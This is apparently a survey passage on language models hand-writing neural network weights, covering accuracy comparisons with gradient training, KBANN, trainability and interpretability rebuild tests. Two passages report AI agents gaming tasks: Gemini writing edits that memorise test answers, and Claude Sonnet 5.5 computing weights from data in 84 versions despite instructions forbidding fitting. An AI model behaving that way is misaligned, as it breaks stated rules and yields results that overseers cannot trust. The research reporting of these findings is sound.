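Skianis and Likas compared the edits with several other methods that used the same 16 examples. One was in-context learning, which puts the examples in the prompt without changing the weights. The others used gradient training. Adam adjusted all the weights, while LoRA and a rank-one update limited the change to a few adjustable numbers. Context distillation trained the model to answer as it would with the examples in its prompt. For the trained models, they chose settings such as the learning rate using 30 more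 labelled items, which the designers never saw.

| Method | Finished runs | All runs | Only the 16 examples | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 79.5% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | not tested | 4.4 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 85.8% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 81.0% | 545,664 |
| Examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | none |
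| Adam, all weights | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 494 million |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 22 million |
| Rank-one update | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 4.4 million |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 494 million |

The designers' finished edits were about as accurate as gradient training, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But some runs reached the turn limit before finishing, and if their final states are included, Opus is less accurate than every trained baseline.

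The column for "only the 16 examples" matters most for sample efficiency, because in the standard set-up about half the runs also used examples that the designer had typed in from its own knowledge. In some runs these covered up to 98% of the hidden test inputs. When Skianis and Likas barred the designers from using any examples beyond the 16, Astra lost 11.6 points and fell below all four trained baselines, while Gemini stayed within 2.5 points of each baseline. Fable's 79.5% comes from only one of the three random splits of the data, on which the baselines scored between 85.5% and 87.5%. Adding the designers' own examples to the training data raised LoRA to 90.7%, level with the designers.

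A designer that knows the task can do without labels. In another condition, Gemini received a one-sentence description of the task and the 16 inputs without their answers. Its finished edits scored 94% on new items, or 83% when unfinished runs are included, compared with 90% for in-context learning with labels. But when Gemini also received the test inputs, again without answers, it often wrote edits that memorised answers to them. Those edits got every test input right but only 0% to 17% of other antonyms, capitals and translations.

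### What the designers wrote

In most runs, the designer copied the effect of in-context learning into the weights. Putting examples in the prompt shifts the last token's residual stream vector in a nearly constant direction, whatever the item is. The designer measured this shift, called the task vector v, by running the model with and without examples, and then rewrote one or more hidden units to add it.

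A hidden unit in this model has two sets of incoming weights, whose results it multiplies together, and one set of outgoing weights. The designer points both incoming sets along a direction k that marks the end of an "Input, Output" prompt. If x is the token's vector, the unit then adds approximately

(k · x)² v

to the stream. At the end of such a prompt k · x is about 1, so the unit adds v. On ordinary text k · x is near 0, so it adds almost nothing.

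A short program can build the same unit without a language model. It did about as well as the language-model designers on antonyms and capitals, but scored 37.5% on translation and close to 0% on arithmetic. The designers detected when the method failed and tried others, such as making the test prompt look like one that the model already answered correctly.

Astra and Gemini had their clearest advantage when they could write down a rule. On adding 7, Astra's edits scored 100%, while Adam averaged 67% and varied widely between splits. Two tasks on the larger Qwen2.5-7B required the model to give a word's length or its last letter. Gemini computed the answers from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary and reached 100% and 99%, compared with 53% and 78% for LoRA. Over the six tasks it finished on that model, Gemini averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for the rank-one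 update. The Qwen2.5-7B results come from a single split of the data.

The edits were also sensitive to prompt wording. When the prompt was worded as a question and answer, accuracy with Fable's edits fell to 13%, compared with 48% for the rank-one update and 89% for in-context learning. The unit responds to a particular prompt format, which the new wording did not match. When Astra was told that the test would use four wordings, its edits averaged 78% across them instead of 32%, though accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. On five further wordings, its edits scored only 21%, in the same range as the trained models.

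Skianis and Likas found that small edits rarely damaged the model as measured by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, but five of the 14 that changed over 10 million did. On Qwen2.5-14B, an edit for the last-letter task reached 99% accuracy but raised perplexity from 4.8 to over 10,000. Edits can also do damage that perplexity doesn't measure. Gemini's edits to the 0.5B model reduced its in-context accuracy on the other five tasks by 13 points on average, and accuracy fell even with two edits of only 4,478 weights.

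### Stopping a language model from looping

In the best-known result of this kind, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's existing ability in mathematics, and the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of problems on which the model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%. Its instruction-following score also tripled, which is more consistent with a general repair than with new mathematical knowledge. Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself in this way.

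As Barry explains, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one looping and one productive, and took the average difference between their residual-stream vectors as the "loop direction", u. It then changed 64 columns of weights in each of two layers by

w → w − 6 (u · w) u

This reverses each column's contribution to looping and multiplies it by five. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) calls this ordinary steering that a competent human researcher would also have tried. *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) objects that Astra could use Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, so it was not simply reading the weights. Astra also did not work from a small number of examples.

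Astra needed about 15 minutes to find the direction, u, and about eight hours to decide which weights to change and by how much. Barry replaced the second step with a linear program, a standard way to find the best solution under linear constraints. The program finds the smallest total change that pushes looping tokens away from u and leaves productive ones almost unchanged. Two runs of about a minute each gave 51.7% on MATH-500 with 16,291 changed weights. In the same tests, Astra's edit gave 50.9% with 130,188 changed weights. Using a simple repetition detector to find u, without a language model, still gave 47.8%.

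In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which edited the model's output stage and raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Part of the edit makes token choice more random, much like raising the sampling temperature, and this part alone gave a score of 21% to 22%.

*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) extends the point to many kinds of edit. Yao runs a network on up to 64 examples, records its internal activity, and calculates the weight change from a formula. This method scored 81.1 on the public editing tasks of the OpenWSP benchmark, compared with 75.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol, though Sol did better in one category. Language models also did better when they could call these formulas. On 15 OpenWSP tasks, Kimi-K3.1 scored 10.3 with its own scripts and 65.7 with Yao's tools. Yao still uses a language model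 to plan tasks with no faulty activity to measure, such as writing a circuit or a game policy from a description.

### Where training catches up

As the number of labelled examples grows, a network with hand-written weights keeps its lead over a trained one longer on text than on images. Articles about sport or business contain words, such as "goalkeeper" or "dividend", that a designer can list without reading any articles. A network trained from random weights has to learn these words from labelled examples. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Opus 5.5 wrote four networks that sort news articles into four topics, and with no data they got about 84% right. Training from random weights reached at most 63.6% with 100 labelled articles and needed thousands to catch up.

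The gap is wider on ARC, a set of school science questions with four possible answers. Opus saw ten of them, with answers, and was free to choose its own architecture. It wrote thousands of short facts as rows of a table. A fixed procedure scores each option by the fact that best connects it with the question:

score = largest value of (k · q)(k · o) over all facts

Here q, k and o mark the concepts in the question, the fact and the option, except that o omits any concept already in the question. For "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", the fact that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly gives the option "hollow bones" a support of 70, while no fact gives any other option more than 22.

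After five rounds of revision using practice questions written by Opus, the table got 54.4% of the test questions right. The best small network trained from random weights on 3,358 labelled questions got 32.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A few thousand questions probably contain too few of the facts needed to answer new ones. Most of the table's advantage over the trained network came from Opus's facts, since an ordinary keyword search over them got about 48%. The table did little better than guessing on MMLU, a benchmark with more advanced questions, because Opus had written down only elementary science.

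A learned network can outperform the table if it is first pretrained on general text. Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained this way and then trained on the 3,358 questions, reached 82.1%, but Gemma 3 270M, a smaller pretrained model, reached only 39.2% with the same questions. On ARC-Challenge, the harder half of the benchmark, the Qwen model got 72% right and Opus's table got 38%, because the table can look up a fact but cannot combine several to reach an answer.

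## Hand-specified weights as the starting point for training

A designer can set a network's weights by hand to encode known rules, then use gradient training to correct mistakes and fill gaps. If the network can already do part of the task, training should need fewer examples than it would from random weights. Researchers have tried this since about 1990, mostly on small networks and often with success. In 2026 they began to train networks that language models had written. Training improved a tractor controller but quickly ruined game-playing networks.

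### Turning rules into a network

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, likened this approach to teaching a student with both an explanation and examples. Their method, KBANN, compiles a set of if-then rules into a network and then trains it. The rules may be only roughly correct, but they must not contain variables or circular dependencies. Each supporting fact becomes an input unit, each intermediate conclusion a hidden unit, and each final conclusion an output unit.

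Each unit outputs the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias. The output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when z = 0. Each condition in a rule gets a weight of +4, or −4 if it has a "not". For the rule "A if B and C and not D", the bias is −6.

| B | C | D | z | Output of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 + 4 − 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
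| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

Only the first row, where the rule holds, gives an output above 0.5. For a rule with P ordinary conditions, the bias is −4(P − ½), so z is 2 when every condition holds and −2 or less when any fails.

Several rules may lead to the same conclusion, such as "A if B, C and D" and "A if D, E, F and G". KBANN gives each rule its own unit and connects both units to A with weights of 4 and a bias of −2, so that either rule is enough to activate A. A single unit could not represent both rules, because its output depends only on the weighted sum of its inputs, and a mix of conditions from the two rules could make that sum large enough to activate it when neither rule holds.

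KBANN then prepares the network to learn what the rules leave out. It adds inputs that an expert considers relevant but no rule uses, and spare hidden units if the user asks for them. It sorts the units into levels by their longest path to an input and adds the missing connections between neighbouring levels, with weights of zero. Finally, it adds a random number to every weight and bias, too small to affect the network's answers but enough to make identical units slightly different. Otherwise, training would change identical units in the same way, and they could never learn different things.

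The choice of 4 is a compromise. The gradient for any weight leading into a sigmoid unit has the slope of the sigmoid, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), as a factor. At z = 2 or −2 the slope is 0.105, about 40% of its maximum, so training can still change the unit. With weights of 40 and a bias of −60, z would be 20 or −20, and the slope would be about two billionths. Such a unit is saturated, meaning that its output is almost exactly 0 or 1 and almost no gradient passes through it.

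Smaller weights have a drawback too, because they make the logic less exact. If two true conclusions with outputs of 0.88 feed into another two-condition rule, its output is 0.74. A further rule that combines two outputs of 0.74 gives 0.48, which is below 0.5 and so counts as false even though both conditions are true. Long chains of rules therefore need larger weights, which are harder to train.

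### Recognising promoters in DNA

A promoter is a stretch of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. A standard test for KBANN uses 106 DNA sequences, each 57 letters long, of which 53 are promoters. Under the rules from biology, a promoter needs a "contact" region and a "conformation" region. The contact region needs two short patterns, one about 35 letters before the start of the gene and the other about ten. The rules list four versions of each pattern.

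Applied strictly, these rules classify all 106 sequences as non-promoters, because real promoters rarely match the patterns exactly, so they are right only half the time. KBANN still benefits from them. In a test published in 1990, Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier trained on 105 sequences, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every sequence. KBANN made four errors, an ordinary trained network made eight, and a method from the biology literature made 12.

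A difference of four sequences is small, and a test that trains on 105 of 106 sequences cannot show how well the method works when examples are scarce. In broader tests on two DNA problems, reported in 1994, Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN did better on new sequences than both methods that learn only from examples and other methods that combine rules with examples. They also found that KBANN benefited from the rules even when they contained a lot of wrong information.

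Rules that reject every promoter can still help as a starting point because training only has to make them less strict. A five-letter pattern becomes a unit with five weights of 4 and a bias of −18, which activates only when all five letters match. If training raises the bias to −14, four matches are enough. The rules already specify which of the 57 positions matter and which belong together, whereas a network with random weights has to learn this from about 100 examples.

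Training can change units so much that the original rules no longer describe them. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik therefore developed a way to turn the trained network back into rules. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the network, and more accurate than those from a system that refined the original rules directly. Many have the form "at least M of these N conditions", which suits a unit whose bias has changed so that it no longer needs every condition to hold.

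### Advice for learners that act

In reinforcement learning, a person can often say what to do in some situations without knowing a complete strategy. Maclin and Shavlik, in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, let an observer occasionally give a learner suggestions, such as "if an enemy is close on the left, move right", in a simple programming language. A method based on KBANN adds each suggestion to the network that estimates how good each action is, and further play refines the suggestion.

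Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, found that good advice significantly increased the expected reward whether it came early or late in training, and that subsequent advice could increase it further. An observer can therefore add a hand-specified part to a network that has already learned other weights. The advice needs to cover only the situations in which the observer knows what to do.

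People can write a whole policy as a decision tree. A tree for balancing a pole on a cart might test whether the pole leans to the right and, if it does, recommend pushing the cart to the right. ProLoNets, which Silva and Gombolay introduced in 2021, turn each test into a unit that outputs σ(α(w · x − c)). The weights w select which features of the input x to test, c is the threshold, and α controls how sharply the output changes from 0 to 1. The network weights each recommended action by how strongly the units' outputs favor the path to it. Training can then adjust the weights, thresholds and recommendations.

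Silva and Gombolay also tested trees from people with no experience of the method. Before training, these trees gave an expected reward more than 80% higher than the baselines did, and after training it was still more than 60% higher, so the baselines did not catch up within the training time allowed.

Even a rough starting network can shorten training. In *Knowledge Injection via ML-based Initialization of Neural Networks*, Hoffmann, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt (2021) trained one network to translate a polynomial into starting weights for another. The translated networks were far from exact, explaining 77% of the variation on average on test polynomials. On 2,500 artificial regression problems, networks with these starting weights needed 64% less training on average than networks with random ones, and 91% of them ended up more accurate.

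This experiment measured passes through the same data, so it shows a reduction in computation, not in the number of examples needed. It also leaves out the computation used to train the translator on 10,000 polynomials. And because the translator was itself trained by gradient descent, the starting weights are not strictly hand-specified.

### Fixing only the signs

A designer may know whether one unit should excite or inhibit another without knowing how strongly. Bhattasali, Zador and Engel (2022) used such knowledge to build a controller for a simulated swimmer, modelled on the nerve circuits that make the roundworm *C. elegans* swim. The controller could already swim fairly well before training. After training, it performed about as well as ordinary networks, with much less experience and far fewer parameters. When they removed parts of the design, they found that fixing the signs of the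 weights was crucial for learning, while the starting weights mainly improved initial performance.

In *Polarity Is All You Need to Learn and Transfer Faster*, Wang, Powell and colleagues (2023) tested weight signs separately on a noisy version of XOR, in which two inputs determine the answer and three others are random. The network has 64 hidden units. A rule makes each unit's output weight positive if the unit's weights for the two relevant inputs have the same sign, and negative if they have opposite signs. For example, a unit with two positive weights responds most when both inputs are high, so it counts as evidence that they agree.

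The sizes of the weights started out random. If a training step changed a weight's sign, the program reset the weight to a small number with the correct sign. These networks took 58% as long as ordinary ones to reach the same accuracy with 60 training examples, and 48% as long with 72. They also needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

Wrong signs can make a solution impossible. In theory, three hidden units are enough for this task with suitable signs, but with random fixed signs a network needs at least 15 for a 99% chance of being able to solve it. With 64 units, random signs did no harm, because enough units had a useful combination by chance. A larger network can therefore compensate for a designer's mistakes, though the designer's knowledge then contributes less.

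Nobody can write down suitable weight signs for recognising photographs, so Wang and colleagues copied them from a network trained on ImageNet. With only 100 training images, this lowered the error by about 7 percentage points on pictures of clothing and 9.4 points on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain remained when training could change the copied signs. When images were scarce, copying and fixing the signs worked better than copying the full weights. However, the signs contain information from more than a million labelled images, so the result supports pretraining more than hand-specification.

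### Game networks that one update can ruin

Further training can ruin game-playing networks written by language models, even though many of them can already win. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann used PPO to train networks that three language models had written for six of the unpublished games. Over 300,000 steps, their average success on held-out levels fell from 50% to 1%, with almost all of the loss in the first 16,000 steps.

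The setting was hard for PPO whatever the starting weights. From random weights it never got above 2%, and an extra reward for getting closer to the goal did not save the written networks. The written networks also worked well in only three or four of the six games. But bad luck in a few games cannot explain why training made working networks fail, so Lehmann tested how much their weights could change before the networks stopped working.

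He added random noise to every weight, scaled to the typical weight size in its layer. Noise of one part in ten million reduced success from 51% to 31%, and one part in ten thousand reduced it to 5%. PPO's first 16,000 steps reduced success to 4%, and a random change of the same size reduced it to 6%. Almost any change as large as PPO's would therefore have ruined the weights, even if its direction was not particularly bad.

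Gentler training did less damage but brought no improvement. One variant changed only the nonzero weights, penalised the network for acting differently from the original, and trained only a separate helper network for the first 50,000 steps. It ended at 8% to 10%. Plain gradient descent with very small steps ended at 22% to 25%. Training did not beat both the written network and PPO from the usual random start in any of 132 combinations of game, designer, method and reward.

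Lehmann then asked the language models for weights that would still work after noise of one part in a thousand. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced such weights with a small loss in success, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The table shows the results for the networks from all three models.

| | Ordinary written weights | Weights written to tolerate noise |
|---|---|---|
| Success before training | 57% | 48% |
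| After noise of one part in 10,000 | 5% | 45% |
| After PPO's first update | 4% | 10% |
| After a random change of the same size | 5% | 14% |
| Size of PPO's first update, relative to the weights | 0.003% | 0.1% |

A network must tolerate its optimiser's updates to keep working during training. The new weights tolerated far more noise, but PPO's first update was also much larger relative to them. Networks that tolerate noise have to avoid very large weights, so a step of the same absolute size probably changes them by a larger proportion. The change reached about 1% in some layers, and noise of that size reduced the success rate of Astra's robust networks from 60% to 10%.

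Astra and Sol improved trained networks much more than training improved the networks the two models had written. When Lehmann asked them to repair networks that PPO had left at 0% to 3%, the repaired networks reached 27% to 96%. But the models almost always replaced more than 99.9% of the weights, so they had effectively written new networks.

### Why large, sparse weights train badly

The large weights that make hand-specified units switch sharply also make the network sensitive to small weight changes. If a signal passes through two later weights of 100, a change of 0.001 in an early weight can change the output by 10. Saturated sigmoid units have the opposite problem, because their gradient is almost zero until the sum reaches the threshold. A network can have both problems at once, in different units.

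Repetition makes the sensitivity worse. In Lehmann's fixed network, which repeats one layer 128 times, a small error that grew by 20% with each repetition would end up more than ten billion times larger. Errors must have grown similarly in the written networks, because the best action typically scored far above the next best, and a tiny error could change the choice only after growing inside the network.

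A less obvious weakness is that training can add connections the hand-specified network left out, since nearly all its weights are zero. PPO usually uses Adam, whose first steps move each weight by about the learning rate, even if its gradient is small. Here the learning rate was 0.0003 and each PPO update consisted of 32 steps, so one update could move a weight by about 0.01. That is a negligible change to a weight of 100, but it turns a weight of zero into a new connection.

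A unit in the network's second layer has 288 incoming weights. If 280 of them are zero and each of those rises by 0.01 while its input is 1, the sum rises by 2.8, enough to make a unit that has to distinguish 5 from 6 give the wrong answer. This is a worst case, but the noise tests also suggest that changes to the zero weights contribute to the failures. When Lehmann added the smallest noise only to the nonzero weights, success fell to 45%, compared with 31% when all the weights received noise.

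Zeros can also prevent learning altogether. If all of a spare unit's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, its output is zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Its incoming weights get none either, because the unit has no effect on the network's output. KBANN's small random numbers solve this problem too.

Some written networks rely on exact cancellation, as the XOR network does when it subtracts 2h₂ from h₁. If two cancelling signals are each 1,000 and one changes by 1%, a difference that should be 0 becomes 10. Rounding alone changed the decisions of 11 of the 60 written networks that Lehmann ran in a faster number format, which keeps about three decimal digits. Training used this format, but training in full precision also ruined the networks.

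### A tractor controller that training improved

The networks with hand-specified weights in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* were much easier to train. Timo Oksanen used a network with 253 weights that steers a tractor along a path of straight lines and curves. Its inputs describe the next stretches of path, the angle of the wheels and the most recent commands, and its output is how fast to turn the wheels. GPT-6 Astra started with every weight at zero and had to choose values that produced a working controller. It could not run code, but it could submit up to 25 versions and see how each performed in simulation.

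Astra's final design used 53 nonzero weights. One part of the network computes the steering angle the path requires, and another turns the wheels towards that angle. Oksanen then trained this network and several others with PPO for 20 million steps each. The table gives the average distance from the path in centimetres, with a large penalty for leaving it altogether.

| Starting weights | Before training | After training |
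|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 3.43 (best run) |
| Zeros plus small random numbers | 268 | about 5 (median run), 3.71 (best run) |
| Astra's design | 4.94 | 3.13 (best run) |
| Trained for a different tractor | 190.53 | 2.78 (best run) |

Before training, Astra's design was about as good as the typical network that started near zero was after 20 million steps. Developing the design also took up to about 1.9 million steps of simulation, for 25 versions on 64 paths each, although Astra saw only summary figures and one recorded drive per version. Training then improved the design by more than a third.

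Every network trained for the same number of steps, so the results show that networks starting from the design ended up better, but not how many training steps the design saved. The best result from random starting weights came from only six runs, so more runs might have closed the small gap between 3.43 and 3.13.

The network trained for a different tractor gave the best final result, even though it initially left the path in most tests. It had already been trained for 20 million steps on a tractor with faster steering. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each repaired this network before further training, which reduced the error from 190.53 to 7.82 and 9.36, respectively. But PPO gave worse results when it started from the repaired networks than from the unrepaired one. A network that performs well at the start can therefore still be hard to improve. The repairs may have removed learned structure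 that PPO could have used, since Claude set 227 of the 253 weights to zero.

Several features of the tractor experiment make large changes less dangerous. The rules limited every weight to between −10 and 10, the network has only a few layers, and its tanh units, which are like sigmoid units but range from −1 to 1, respond gradually. In some runs Oksanen also added small random numbers to the zeros before training. The reward depends on the distance from the path at every moment, so a slightly worse controller gets a slightly lower reward, whereas a network that breaks in a game may stop winning entirely. PPO stayed close to Astra's design but filled in most of the zeros, leaving between 190 and 250 weights larger than 0.01. The controller became more accurate but lost the sparseness that made it easy to read.

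### Compiled tables that training cannot change

Another way to protect a hand-specified part is to freeze it and train the rest of the network around it. Kim did this with the language model whose stored weights are mostly tables of text statistics. Gemini 4 Neon designed the program that fills these tables. Some tables record which tokens tend to follow the last one to five tokens, and others cover groups of synonyms, related concepts and explicit rules for phrases. At each position, the tables supply candidates for the next token, and a trained network with 103 million parameters learns how much to rely on each candidate.

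Kim trained this network and an otherwise identical one without tables on the same 10 billion tokens. The tables reduced perplexity on new documents from 52.1 to 46.4. Kim estimates that a network without tables would have to be about 1.5 times larger to achieve this. Average accuracy on ten tasks rose by 1.2 percentage points. Larger tables gave better results at every size tested, with no sign of levelling off.

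The comparison favours the tables in one respect, because they include statistics from another 31.8 billion tokens that neither network trained on. A fair test of sample efficiency would train the plain network on all 41.8 billion tokens, or build the tables from only the 10 billion that both networks trained on. The experiment does show that counting can make use of more text with little compute, and that a network can learn to use a large hand-designed component without changing it.

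### What makes a start trainable

The successful designs all point towards useful features, and small changes to their weights cause only small changes in behaviour. The promoter rules were completely wrong as a classifier, but training could correct them gradually. Many of the game networks implemented the rules correctly but failed when their weights changed by one part in ten thousand. A rough design that responds smoothly to weight changes can therefore be a better starting point for training than an accurate one that depends on exact values.

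The size of the training steps matters as much as the hand-specified weights, and a designer can check both before training by making random changes to the weights as large as the optimiser's first update. If those changes ruin the network, training probably will too. The designer can then use smaller weights, smaller steps or a gentler type of unit, or freeze the hand-specified part and train new weights beside it. In the game networks, smaller steps preserved some of the skill but did not add to it. To improve a network, training also needs feedback that shows which small changes are improvements.

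It is unclear which of these conditions matters most, because the tractor and the games differ in units, weight limits, depth and rewards all at once. A more informative experiment would be to write the same strategy into two networks, one with sharp units and large weights and one with smooth units and small weights, and train both on the same reward. The experiment should also include a network pretrained on a related task, since that was the best starting point for the tractor.

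## Tests of whether hand-specified networks are easier to understand

Designers often call a network interpretable because they can explain how they built it. *WEIGHTS & CACHES* (Hoo, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that GPT-6 Astra wrote to make predictions from tables of data. Astra filled in 0.42% of the transformer's 3.7 million weights. Attention compares each new row with the labelled ones, and the network combines the evidence column by column, a form of naive Bayes. Its average AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.876 for a pretrained version. Hoo and colleagues call the algorithm interpretable because each written weight has a purpose, but they did not test whether another reader could recover that purpose. Other groups ran such tests in November 2026, mostly with language models as the readers.

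### Writing a network, then rebuilding it from 200 words

The most direct test comes from Mehta and colleagues, who call their method interpretable weight-space programming. A coding agent starts from a file that defines a small transformer and has an empty function for setting the weights. It fills in the function and revises it after each score on the visible examples. The agent is told not to use training or fitting of any kind. It is also told to reach the highest accuracy it can and, among equally accurate networks, to choose the one whose structure a person can best understand. The agent may change the architecture or add lookup tables, but the network itself must compute the answer.

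The software could not stop an agent from breaking these rules, so Mehta and colleagues audited the results. A separate language model read the saved networks and the agent's logs, looking for training, other violations and changes that a person could not follow. A program also reran the weight-setting code on altered task data. If the weights changed, the agent had computed them from the data. This check found no cases among Claude Opus 5.5's 1,334 versions, although 31 of them could not be checked. It found 84 cases with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, and another 215 versions could not be checked. The results leave out the networks that failed the audit.

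The agents worked on 13 tasks with exact rules, such as multiplication, sorting and rewriting dates, and on four language tasks. Opus made two runs at each exact task, and all 26 networks got every one of 2,000 new examples right. A typical run solved the task within the first tenth of its attempts and spent the rest making the network smaller. The smallest network that got all the visible examples right had a median size of 166 parameters with Opus, 41,600 with Sonnet and 100,000 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Nearly all the networks from the two weaker agents were just as accurate, so hand-specified networks are not necessarily small.

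In the rebuild test, one Opus session read the code of Opus's best network for each task and wrote a description of at most 200 words. Two fresh sessions then each tried to rebuild the network from that description. A control session had only the task.

| | Built from the description | Built without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 13 exact tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Size compared with the original, exact tasks | 1.74 times | 2,043 times |
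| Correlation with the original's errors, language tasks | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The control shows that accuracy on the exact tasks is not evidence of understanding. The difference in network size shows that the description had an effect, but the control sessions included no request for small networks. Such a request alone might have removed much of the difference.

The language tasks are more informative because the original networks make mistakes on them, and a reader who understands a network should be able to reproduce those mistakes. One task sorts questions by the type of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number. Opus's best network for this task checks for about 400 keyword patterns in a fixed order of priority and reached 87% accuracy. The description gives this order and also predicts typical errors, such as putting long questions that begin with "what is the" and contain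 no known keyword in the class for definitions and descriptions.

Opus's best network for judging sentiment has one unit for each of 1,515 word patterns, followed by an attention layer that reverses positive evidence when it comes after a word like "not". Rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on the language tasks. The original networks scored well above the simple baseline on three of the four language tasks. On the fourth, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, they did worse than always giving the most common answer.

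### Two networks for the greatest common divisor

One of the exact tasks is to find the greatest common divisor of two three-digit numbers, the largest number that divides both. An Opus network does this with a version of Euclid's algorithm. Any number that divides A and B also divides their difference, so replacing the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. For 84 and 36, the pairs are:

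(84, 36) → (48, 36) → (12, 36) → (24, 12) → (12, 12) → (0, 12) → (12, 0)

The last pair no longer changes, and the answer is 12. The network does this with a single block of three ReLU units that it repeats 1,000 times. One way to set the three units is

h₁ = ReLU(A − B), h₂ = ReLU(B − A), h₃ = ReLU(A)
new A = h₁ + h₂
new B = h₃ − h₁

In the first step, h₁ is 48, h₂ is 0 and h₃ is 84, which gives (48, 36). The slowest three-digit pairs, such as 999 and 1, take exactly 1,000 steps. A reader can therefore prove that these settings work for every permitted pair, which no test on 2,000 examples could show.

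Opus's best network for this task is more compact but harder to follow. In each of 12 rounds, it replaces A with its distance from the nearest multiple of 64B, does the same with 16B, 4B and B, and then swaps the two numbers. If A is 84 and B is 36, the first two replacements leave A unchanged. The multiple of 4B nearest to 84 is 144, so A becomes 60. The multiple of B nearest to 60 is 72, so A becomes 12. The swap gives (36, 12), and the next round gives (12, 0).

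This takes two rounds instead of six steps, but the reader has to work out why the factors are 64, 16, 4 and 1. Each replacement works only if A is at most twice the multiple, and it leaves A at no more than half the multiple, so the next multiple must be at least a quarter as large. The agents' instructions suggest the number of parameters as a rough guide to interpretability, but here the network with fewer parameters needs more explanation.

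### Models of the visual cortex

Mehta and colleagues studied how to predict brain activity, a problem for which no textbook contains an algorithm. They used functional MRI recordings of five people who looked at 25,052 photographs. The recordings give the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. Over the course of 600 attempts, Gemini 4 Carbon wrote a program that turns a photograph into 9,996 numbers, called features, without using the recordings. A separate program then fitted a ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, to predict each voxel's response from the features.

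So only the features are hand-specified. A reader can tell from the code what each feature measures, but the thousands of weights that combine the features for each voxel are learned from data.

The final program has 865 lines and 14 named computations. "Gabor energy" measures stripes and edges of a given width and direction, "surface geometry" sorts local shading into shapes such as pits and ridges, and "contour curvature" measures how sharply edges bend. Mehta and colleagues tested the features on a second dataset with different participants, refitting only the regression. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured responses. AlexNet is a network trained to recognise objects in photographs.

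| Features | Early visual areas | Higher visual areas |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| Best of seven interpretable models | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| All seven combined | lower than Gemini's | 0.283 |
| AlexNet | about the same as Gemini's | 0.391 |

The written features beat the older interpretable models in every area but did much worse than AlexNet in the higher areas, which respond to categories such as faces and places. Mehta and colleagues suggest this is because the agents combine many shallow computations and do not build deep hierarchies.

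Naming the computations does not show which ones matter. Average surface geometry accounted for 38% of the fitted prediction in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But when the researchers removed it and refitted the regression, the squared correlation fell by only 1.5%, because the remaining features could replace most of its contribution. In each area, between 88% and 96% of the squared correlation did not depend on any single computation.

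Rebuilding the program from a description also lost more performance here than on the exact tasks. Four sessions, working from a 185-word description, wrote features that scored 0.451 on average on the original dataset. Gemini's features scored 0.488 and standard Gabor filters scored 0.430, so the rebuilt programs recovered only 37% of Gemini's improvement over the filters. Their predictions still resembled the original program's (0.86 to 0.88) more than those of an AlexNet layer with similar accuracy did (0.81), so the description contained some information specific to this program. Descriptions of earlier versions were nearly as useful, which suggests that a description of about 200 words captures the main design but not the later refinements.

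A similar experiment with sound recordings and electrodes in the brain included sessions that received no description. Predictions from the rebuilt features correlated at 0.63 with the original's predictions, compared with 0.50 for the sessions without a description.

Readability was most useful in an experiment with spoken stories, where Claude Opus 4.7 wrote features to predict brain responses from the words. One step raised its score from 0.067 to 0.104, above the 0.079 scored by GPT-2 XL, a trained language model. A reader could see from the code, though not from the score, that the new features encoded only how far the story had progressed and that the gain had nothing to do with language. The features raised the score because measured responses in this dataset start high and end low in every scan, whatever the story is about. On other stories, with the start and end of each scan removed,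 the same step lowered the score from 0.030 to 0.023.

### Reading the weights back into a program

In these rebuild tests, the session that wrote the description had read the code that sets the weights, sometimes with the designer's comments. A trained network has no such code. For the greatest common divisor, the description repeats the file's claim that the network makes no errors on any of the million pairs.

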